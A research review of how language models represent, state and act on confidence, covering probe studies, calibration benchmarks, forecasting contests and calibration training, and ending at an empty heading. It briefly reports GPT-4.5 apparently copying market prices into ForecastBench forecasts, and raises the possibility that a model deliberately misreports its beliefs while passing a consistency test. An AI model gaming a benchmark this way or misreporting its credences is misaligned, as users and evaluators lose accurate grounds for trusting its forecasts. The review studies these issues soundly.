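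Each probe reads its quantity along a direction, a weighted combination of the network's internal values. Miao and Ungar compared the directions for accuracy and stated confidence by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Accuracy and stated confidence could still be related, because activity along two perpendicular directions can rise and fall together from question to question. But Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and these were about as far apart as random sets.

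The wording of the prompt mattered too. In another comparison, Miao and Ungar subtracted the model's average activity at low confidence from its average activity at high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, although their prompt asked the model for its rating before it had written any of the solution.

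Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. To correct this, they adjusted each model's activity so that its stated confidence moved towards the probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this improvement comes from the researchers' own marking, since they trained the probe on questions they had already marked.

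Stated confidence has an identifiable source inside the network. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it. In experiments mainly on Gemma 3 27B, they found that the activity at the line break right after the answer was crucial. A language model reads from left to right, so this activity cannot depend on a later request for a rating. When the researchers copied it from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying it between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect.

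In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the network's access to the question and answer while it produced the rating. This had no more effect than a control. But blocking access to the line break changed the first token of about 21% of ratings in a short prompt, compared with about 10% in the control. They conclude that the network computes a confidence while it generates the answer, stores it and later retrieves it. They regard this as the main route in the cases they studied, but not necessarily the only one.

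The stored confidence contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Even so, stated confidence was no better at identifying errors than the average token probability of the answer (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). The experiments also show a weakness of probes, which could read confidence at places in the text where changing the activity had no effect on the model's rating.

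*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these numbers guides what a model does. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to decline. The models tended to decline questions on which their confidence had been low in the first round. Stated confidence helped predict which questions a model declined even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers. In Gemma 3 27B, adding activity typical of high confidence made the model decline less often, and subtracting it made the model decline more often. The researchers conclude that stated confidence and token probability each capture only part of a richer internal state. If so, neither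 number fully measures the model's credence.

A belief should also last from one turn of a conversation to the next. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game. A model received a list of ten numbers or ten named things, secretly chose one, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that their question could not affect the game. GPT-4o changed its choice on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% of turns with named things, and at least once in every game.

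Reasoning mode did not reliably reduce changes in the models' answers. With numbers, it raised the rate of change from 38% to 54% in DeepSeek-V3.1 but lowered it from 100% to 71% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fine-tuning that penalised these changes reduced the rate from 37% to 14% in Qwen-2.5-14B. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The choices drifted unless the text of the conversation included the chosen item, probably because the models never stored a choice and produced one whenever someone asked. This is weaker evidence about credences in facts, because what a model learned in training stays in its weights throughout a conversation. But a clear answer to "What did you choose?" doesn't prove that the model had chosen anything before the question.

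### Testing a reported belief against choices

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on the probability it states, using only the model's text output. The researchers give the model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they give it the same details and ask for a decision. They compare both answers with the patient's actual condition, which the model never sees. If the model acts on its stated probability, its decisions should provide no information about the patient's condition beyond what that probability already provides.

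The first condition is

a ⊥ θ | p

where a is the action, θ is the patient's true state and p is the stated probability. It means that among patients with the same stated probability, the action must not help to predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% chance of having the condition, and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 have the condition but only 20 of the others do, the model fails. Its stated 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its decisions drew on information that the 60% did not include. A miscalibrated model can pass, as long as patients with the same stated probability are also alike in the belief that drives its decisions.

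The second condition is that choices shift with the stated probability. Let d(a) be the value of action a if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is healthy, and let q(a, p) be the share of cases in which the model chooses a when it states p. For any two stated probabilities p < p′,

Σ q(a, p) d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) d(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model has to move towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nobody knows how a language model values a missed diagnosis, so Yamin and colleagues search for any set of values that satisfies the inequality. The model fails only if no such set exists.

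Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rationality, which covers agents that tend to choose options with higher expected value, even if they sometimes choose at random or lean towards a default policy. Such agents can have any preferences, as long as the value of an action depends only on the action and the patient's true state. Without this restriction, any choices could pass the test, because they could be explained as a preference for certain actions for certain patients. Yamin and colleagues prove that choices meet both conditions if and only if they could have come from an agent that is rational in this sense and whose beliefs are the stated probabilities.

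The researchers ran the test on four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used simulated cases of children with fever or persistent crying, drawn from probability models that a paediatrics expert built. Each task had 200 cases and was repeated five times. In each case, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which makes 16 combinations of task and model.

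All 16 failed the first condition. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much the action reduced the program's mean squared error, averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
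|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models they tested, but the averages include some large gaps. In the heart disease task, the action reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not restore the first condition, because relabelling "90%" as "80%" adds no information about individual patients.

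A model can fail the first condition without hiding anything. If it acts on a credence of 63% in one case and 57% in another but reports both as 60%, its actions can reveal a difference that its reports don't show. Random variation between reports has the same effect.

The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the data were consistent with no shift between some neighbouring levels of probability. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly broke the condition. On the crying task, Llama 4 Scout's choices shifted more strongly with its stated probabilities than in any other combination, yet by one statistical measure its actions also revealed the most additional information. A model's choices can therefore depend both on its stated probability and on information that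 the probability leaves out.

Meeting both conditions would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to a failure to disprove the report. An agent that reports beliefs and chooses actions at random meets the first condition, and a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass the whole test while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Whether there is a credence to measure

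The test by Yamin and colleagues shows whether a model behaves as if it had certain credences. Keeling and Street ask whether it actually has them. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it literally, as a claim about an internal state that helps explain what the model does. They consider it plausible that such states exist but find the evidence inconclusive.

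The main argument that models have credences is that this would explain some of their abilities. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe its layout, which it could do if it had degrees of confidence about where things are. But Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Probes do not establish that models have credences either. They show that a network's activity contains information about which sentences are true, but a system whose desires happened to correlate with the truth would also contain such information. And a network that represents a sentence as true does not necessarily represent how probable it is.

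Keeling and Street then argue that existing methods could fail to measure credences even if models have them. A measurement is trustworthy only if some mechanism makes the measured number depend on the credence, and they found no adequate account of one. The experiments on stored confidence in Gemma, published two years later, fill part of this gap by identifying an internal state that forms before anyone requests a rating and helps cause the rating. The experiments don't establish whether this state is a credence or some other evaluation of the answer.

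Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it treats a sentence and its negation consistently, works for combinations of sentences, and does not change when someone rewords a claim.
- Uniformity: the same method can read it in every subject, from geography to arithmetic.
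- Use: the model draws on it when it produces its output.

A state can meet each criterion to different degrees, and no single criterion is enough to make it a belief. For example, the probes that failed on negated sentences had been accurate on the original ones. A network could also be coherent while tracking what most Westerners believe instead of what is true. Yamin and colleagues offer their test as a practical version of the criterion of use. The accuracy signal that Miao and Ungar found is informative but has little influence on the model's ratings. The state at Gemma's line break influences the ratings but predicts errors only moderately well.

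Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that coherence is out of reach for the outputs of any system that works by predicting the next word. The argument has three premises:

1. A language model answers with the most probable continuation of a text, or with a random draw from the probable ones.
2. In an ideally rational model, token probabilities respect meaning. The probability of "yes" to a question, for example, equals the probability of "no" to its negation.
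3. Such a model is uncertain about which statements of probability are correct, so it spreads its token probabilities over several of them.

In Goldstein's example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its token probabilities between three views of how likely they are:

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
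| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent, but taking the most probable answer to each question gives an incoherent set. The first view supplies the most probable answers for A and for B, but the other two views agree on "A or B" and together outweigh it. If the model bets at these prices, it pays a total of $70 for two $100 tickets, one on A and one on B, and sells a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30. It must hand over any winnings from the first two tickets to the buyer of the third, so it always loses $40. A rational person with the same uncertainty would report the weighted averages, which are coherent. Goldstein constructs a similar example for preferences, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and would pay a small sum for each swap.

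On many theories, a system has beliefs only if they largely fit together and combine with its desires to produce action. People are often inconsistent too, but Goldstein attributes their inconsistencies to noise or specific biases that disturb an underlying tendency to act rationally, whereas a language model's would follow directly from how it produces text.

One reply is that the examples assume a separate conversation for each question. A model whose context includes its earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B can answer 70% for "A or B". Goldstein accepts this, but notes that the beliefs would then exist only within a single conversation. A test that uses a new conversation for each question could not detect them.

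A second reply is that the beliefs are inside the model, where they could be coherent even if the outputs are not. *Are language models rational?* (2024) defines a model's credence as the token probability on affirmative answers divided by the total on affirmative and negative answers. This calculation gave 0.75 in the earlier example, and Keeling and Street's objection about "probably" applies to it. Goldstein objects instead that token probabilities and probe readings do not play the role of beliefs, because they do not combine with desires to select an action.

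The abstention experiments weaken this objection. Changing a confidence signal inside Gemma changed whether the model answered or declined, and models declined more or less readily when the researchers told them to use a different confidence threshold. This behavior resembles that of an agent weighing the risk of an error, but it does not show that the models want to avoid errors.

The third reply rejects the premise about uncertainty, because a model could put nearly all its token probability on "21%" as the answer for A, and do the same for the other averages. Goldstein responds that next-word prediction rewards a model for spreading its probabilities over the different continuations that appear in its training text. That response is convincing for a model that only imitates text, but less convincing for one with further training. Training that rewards stated probabilities by their Brier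 score would favour 21%, because that answer has the best expected score. A model in reasoning mode can also calculate the average before it answers.

Goldstein's examples therefore show a risk that training may reduce, though experiments are needed to measure by how much. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that language models can be exploited through such bets and trades, and that interventions can reduce the violations. A system can fall short of ideal rationality and still have beliefs, as people do.

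### Calibration without belief

Researchers can measure calibration without settling which number counts as a model's belief. ECE and the Brier score require only a probability and an outcome for each case. A printed table of disease rates by age has no beliefs, but anyone with a clinic's records can check whether its figures are calibrated. Keeling and Street recognise that researchers can take this practical approach, eliciting useful probabilities without making claims about credences. They object only that it does not fit the stated aims of many researchers, who want models to be honest about their own confidence. A model could be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated person, without reporting any state of its own.

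Which number matters depends on who makes the decision. A doctor who reads a model's 80% and then decides on treatment needs that figure to be calibrated, however it was produced. If the model itself decides, the calibration of its stated probabilities is useful to know only to the extent that its actions follow them. In the heart disease task, every model's actions carried information beyond its stated probabilities, so a developer could not have fully explained the decisions from those probabilities.

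A calibration score depends on both the model and the method used to obtain its probabilities. On the same mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar measured an expected calibration error of 68.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B with token probabilities and 14.9 with stated confidence. A test of updating also has to use the same method before and after the evidence. For example, a model might state 90% confidence in a claim but give it a token probability of 70%. A researcher who takes the prior from stated confidence and the posterior from token probability will then record a fall of 20 points, even if the model has received no evidence.

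## How well calibrated current models are

The quickest way to test calibration is to ask questions with known answers, since researchers can mark thousands of answers at once. Michael and colleagues gave eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

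This average combines errors in opposite directions. The models tended to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as some of the results for two OpenAI models show:

| Test | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy | o3 confidence | o3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (law school admission test) | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| Reading comprehension (college admission test) | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |
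| Science trivia | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading test, although it got far fewer of the puzzles right. The newer o3 did well on the puzzles but was underconfident.

Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. Confidence carries some information about accuracy but changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If a model's average confidence stays between 75% and 90% on every test, it will look overconfident when it gets 40% right and underconfident when it gets 97% right. The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

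In one of the six sets, the prompt presented an answer as the model's own earlier work and asked how likely it was to be correct. The researchers had supplied the answers themselves, and only 52% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, while o3's was 54%.

### A test with exact probabilities

Tests on different subjects differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which they could vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model has to guess the age at which a 25-year-old American man will die and give the probability that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the person's sex, their current age and the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

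Official US life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, it is

Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) is the chance that the person survives to age i and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. If a model guesses 78 with 35% confidence and the tables give 30%, it is 5 points overconfident on that question. On an ordinary test, one answer can only be right or wrong, and researchers need many answers to see a gap of that size.

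With a margin of 1 year, the models were overconfident. Their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability that they were right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' guesses had only a slightly higher average chance of being right (54.2% against 52.8%), so most of the difference in ECE came from how confident the models were in their guesses. The extreme case was Claude Haiku 3, a chat model whose confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the difficulty of the question.

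Life tables are public, so some models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the models' written reasoning for specific figures from the tables. It found strong signs of such figures in just over 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. The low ECE of these three models may therefore reflect recall of the tables more than good judgement of uncertainty.

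The two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed almost no such signs. Their ECEs were 0.040 and 0.063, both still lower than the 0.085 of GPT-4o, the best chat model. This is better evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated, although it comes from only two models, one of which judged its own responses.

### Newer models on private questions

Public test questions can also end up in training data. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions and kept them private. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are exact calculations, and a quarter ask for particular words in well-known books. The rest ask about facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers put each question three times to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5,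 Claude and Gemini.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, answering 82.7% of questions correctly. The researchers name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but they measure calibration by the Brier score, and both models scored 0.103. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Claude had fewer right answers, so its confidence must have been a better guide to whether each answer was right. Claude was still underconfident in all four categories.

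The differences further down the ranking were much larger. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5 only up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. But 200 questions are hardly enough to resolve such differences. If two sets of probabilities typically differ by 0.2, the difference between their scores can have a standard deviation of up to 0.014 under MacKay's bound. The human comparison is even weaker because it rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105.

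On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. The researchers count this as underconfidence. The wrong options may also have been less plausible than intended, so that a model could often pick the right one without knowing the fact.

Calibration is easy to confuse with abstention, which is how often a model declines to answer when it does not know. Some published "hallucination rates" measure abstention by counting how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. A model that always guesses has the worst possible rate, but it is perfectly calibrated if it gives 25% confidence to each guess among four options and a quarter of the guesses are right. A model that nearly always declines may still be badly overconfident in the few answers it gives.

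ConfidenceBench treats each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A model that refused every question would therefore have an expected score of 0.1875, which is better than the scores of five of the models tested. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models on the questions about books, usually because of copyright, so these models' scores partly reflect a policy on quotation. The results may not apply to models released since.

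### Training and rescaling

Developers can improve calibration by rewarding it in training. One method that Wang and colleagues tested gives the model a reward for each response of

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score, so the reward favours honest confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They then tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets on other subjects, mostly general knowledge and reading. The table gives its average ECE in percentage points:

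| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| The same reward after preparatory fine-tuning | 8.6 | 18.2 |

The calibration reward improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects, but less than in mathematics. Used alone, it removed 58% of the calibration error in mathematics and 34% on other subjects. With preparatory fine-tuning, it removed 75% and 61%, but the remaining expected calibration error (ECE) of 18 points on other subjects is still large. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration on those subjects worse than it was before training.

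Wang and colleagues added the preparatory step because a model in this kind of training learns only from the confidence levels it states. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, so it had little chance to learn that low confidence gets a higher reward on a hard question. They show mathematically that the pressure to change how often the model states a given confidence is proportional to how often it already states it.

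To widen the range, they collected 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence. A right answer's target was halfway between 100% and the share of answers to that question that were right. A wrong answer's target was halfway between that share and 0%. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average target across all answers to the question is 40%. The model then trained on equal numbers of answers at each target level. It learned confidence from all of these answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

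Discrimination improved less in other subjects than in mathematics. On the final mathematics tests, AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, although discrimination did not improve during the training run with the calibration reward. On other subjects, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, or to 0.71 with the preparatory step. The hard-easy effect persisted after training with the reward alone. Accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower.

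A cheaper remedy is to leave the model as it is and correct its probabilities afterwards. A common method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

Researchers fit a and b to answers they have already marked. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). If a is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination.

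The hard-easy effect suggests that such a correction may fail on a new subject. GPT-4o's typical confidence of 86% would have to be lowered to about 36% to match its accuracy on the logic puzzles. On the reading test, the model stated 79% confidence and was right 93% of the time, so the same correction would make its mild underconfidence severe.

### Forecasts of future events

ForecastBench is a benchmark that collects probabilities for future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, gives as one advantage that models cannot have memorised the answers. A new round of 500 questions appears every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" generated from sources such as stock prices and temperature records. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events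 or estimate their probabilities.

The benchmark reports results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. A Brier score of 0.04 gives an index of 80, and perfect foresight gives 100. The official leaderboard adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty before computing the index. Like the Brier score, the index measures more than calibration.

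The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people the company Good Judgment selected for their accuracy on earlier questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into parts, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final forecast.

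The institute, which runs the benchmark, tested whether the superforecasters' lead could be due to chance. The p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was 0.41 for Cassi, which means that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as Cassi's about 41% of the time. Such a result is compatible with parity but does not prove it. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

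Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison the same month. The company pointed out that the superforecasters had made their predictions once, in July 2024, while AI developers kept improving their systems. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and done little updating, although research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams outperform individuals. The company also objected that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

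But its objection about the date is sound. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute concedes becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

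A series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters and many AI systems answer the same questions in the same period. The platform hides the professionals' forecasts so nobody can copy them. The main result is a score comparing the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

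The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a further score of −0.26 (Wilson, 2026). Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system in the summer tournament. Hatch points out that these professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so the tournaments don't settle the original dispute. But they are direct evidence that the best AI systems have come close to skilled human forecasters.

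### What copying the market price earns

For each market question, ForecastBench participants can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. If the market puts an event at 36%, a system can answer 36% without considering any evidence about the event. Prices reflect the information of many traders and are fairly accurate, so a system that copies them will be fairly accurate too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did roughly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

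Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what this strategy earns, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions with known outcomes. To adjust for difficulty, the benchmark compares each forecast with the market price on the day the forecast was due:

Market index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

Here A is the forecaster's mean Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's mean Brier score over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Copying the market's price on the due date would make A zero and give an index of 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with an A of about 0.0076, so copying it gives an index of 70.9.

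| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

When the test models weren't shown the market price, they did little better than if they had always answered 50%. When they were shown it, they did worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than simply copying the market price would have.

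Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The standard is demanding because the due-date price reflects ten more days of information than the price in the prompt. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone.

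The index also changes when the pool of questions changes. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because C had risen, although their forecasts had not changed. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable.

A forecast close to the market price does not prove that the system copied it, since a system that reads the same news as the traders may reach the same number. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a market's 36% seemed about right. But a second analysis also suggests that most models add little to the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the information added by leading models was close to zero and did not grow with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round available.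 The analysis appeared shortly before Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment cites a similar case in which the *Financial Times* tested an AI system's forecasts of US interest rate decisions. The system was as accurate as the market, and it named market-based trackers as a main source in its explanations. A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of inference unless the forecaster is clearly more accurate than the market price.

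### Revising a forecast when news arrives

A forecaster can be accurate on average and still react badly to a particular piece of news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested how models react to news, using 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related headline. Each model forecast the question with and without the headline. The researchers compared the difference between the two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. They did not use the outcomes, because a reasonable forecast can look wrong when an unlikely event happens.

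Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' forecasts moved too little, but often in the right direction. Their main results hardly support the second claim. The models' changes matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 21–35% of cases, and picking one of the three at random would match 33%. The best model reached 49% when the researchers asked it only for the direction. Adding all the earlier headlines mostly made the larger models' results worse.

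The design explains part of this poor result. The models stated their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, while any movement of the crowd counted as a change. If the crowd went from 60% to 63%, a model could only stay at 6 or jump to 7. The crowd could also have read much more than one headline. A second measure, based on token probabilities, ignored changes below 5 percentage points and gave similar results. But it averaged the probabilities of all the words in an answer, and that average need not match the model's credence in the event. The six models were also small (at most 8 billion weights), so the results are weak evidence about the systems at the top of today's leaderboards.

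Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system designed to revise its forecasts step by step. It runs mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and starts each question at 50%. At every step, the model chooses an action, such as a web search, and rewrites a short record of its beliefs, which contains a probability, the main evidence on each side and open questions. After at most ten steps, it submits a forecast. The system combines five independent runs by averaging their log-odds.

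Murphy tested the system on 400 past ForecastBench questions and blocked information from after the forecast date. On market questions, the system had a Brier Index of 85.2, against 81.5 for the market price, and was the only method tested that significantly beat the price. These figures lack the leaderboard's adjustment for difficulty, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. Live forecasts would be stronger evidence, because answers can leak into a test on past events. A later check found that 1.5% of the search results the system had read contained information from after the forecast date.

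In versions without market prices, removing the written record of beliefs lowered the overall index by 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 for removing web search. Running all the searches at once, instead of choosing each one based on the last, lowered the index by 3.8 points.

Rescaling, by contrast, made no significant difference to the full system's overall score. When the same language model had prices and base rates but no search or other tools, rescaling with a separate adjustment for each source of questions raised its index by 2.7 points, while a single correction for all questions left it almost unchanged. So a correction that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Murphy fitted and tested these corrections on the same sources, so the experiment does not show how they would work on a new subject.

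When the system revises a forecast, the model picks the new probability by judgement and explains the change in words, rather than calculating it with Bayes' rule as the system's name suggests. In one run, the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It raised its probability from 5% to 65% on evidence of a presidential order to rename the gulf and a changed label on Google Maps. This jump implies a likelihood ratio of about 35, which the model never estimated. It later found that the site used static map images, which take longer to update, and submitted a forecast of 28%. The site did not display the new name before the deadline.

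Murphy cites a 2025 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which prompts that asked for explicit Bayesian reasoning made forecasts less accurate. The study tested 38 ways of wording a forecasting prompt on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and most made little difference. Those models are now old, and telling a model to reason in a Bayesian way does not ensure that it chooses sensible likelihoods or does the arithmetic correctly.

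## Why good calibration does not show Bayesian updating

A forecaster can be calibrated without updating correctly, or the reverse. In the clinic example, the base rate is 30% and the test is right 80% of the time. Suppose three programs estimate each visitor's chance of having the condition. The base-rate program ignores the test and always estimates 30%. The correct-prior program starts at 30% and applies Bayes' rule to the test result. The high-prior program applies Bayes' rule just as accurately but starts at 60%.

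| Program | Before the test | After a positive | After a negative | Long-run ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.210 |
| Correct-prior | 30% | 63% | 10% | 0 | 0.143 |
| High-prior | 60% | 86% | 27% | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| *Actual share with the condition* | 30% | 63% | 10% | | |

The base-rate program is perfectly calibrated but never updates. The high-prior program changes the odds exactly as Bayes' rule requires, yet only 63% of the people to whom it gives an 86% chance of having the condition actually have it. It still gets a better Brier score than the base-rate program, because its forecasts help distinguish people who have the condition from those who don't.

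A program can also be calibrated while using only part of the evidence. If every visitor takes two independent tests, a program that ignores the second will still assign probabilities of 63% or 10% and be calibrated. Using both results would give 87%, 30% or 3%.

On a limited number of cases, the program that never updates tends to look slightly better calibrated. With 1,000 visitors, chance alone gives the base-rate program an average ECE of about 0.012 and the correct-prior program about 0.013. This problem is general. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all of a forecaster's forecasts with their average never raises its measured error, whatever the outcomes, under ECE or any other calibration measure known at the time. Picking models by ECE alone therefore slightly favors models that ignore evidence.

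Hartline and colleagues designed a measure without this flaw. It splits the probability scale at a point, adds up the signed errors on each side, squares the two totals, and averages the result over all possible split points. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets the lowest expected value. But as the number of cases grows, the measure approaches zero for every calibrated forecaster, so on a large sample it hardly distinguishes the base-rate program from the correct-prior program.

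### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

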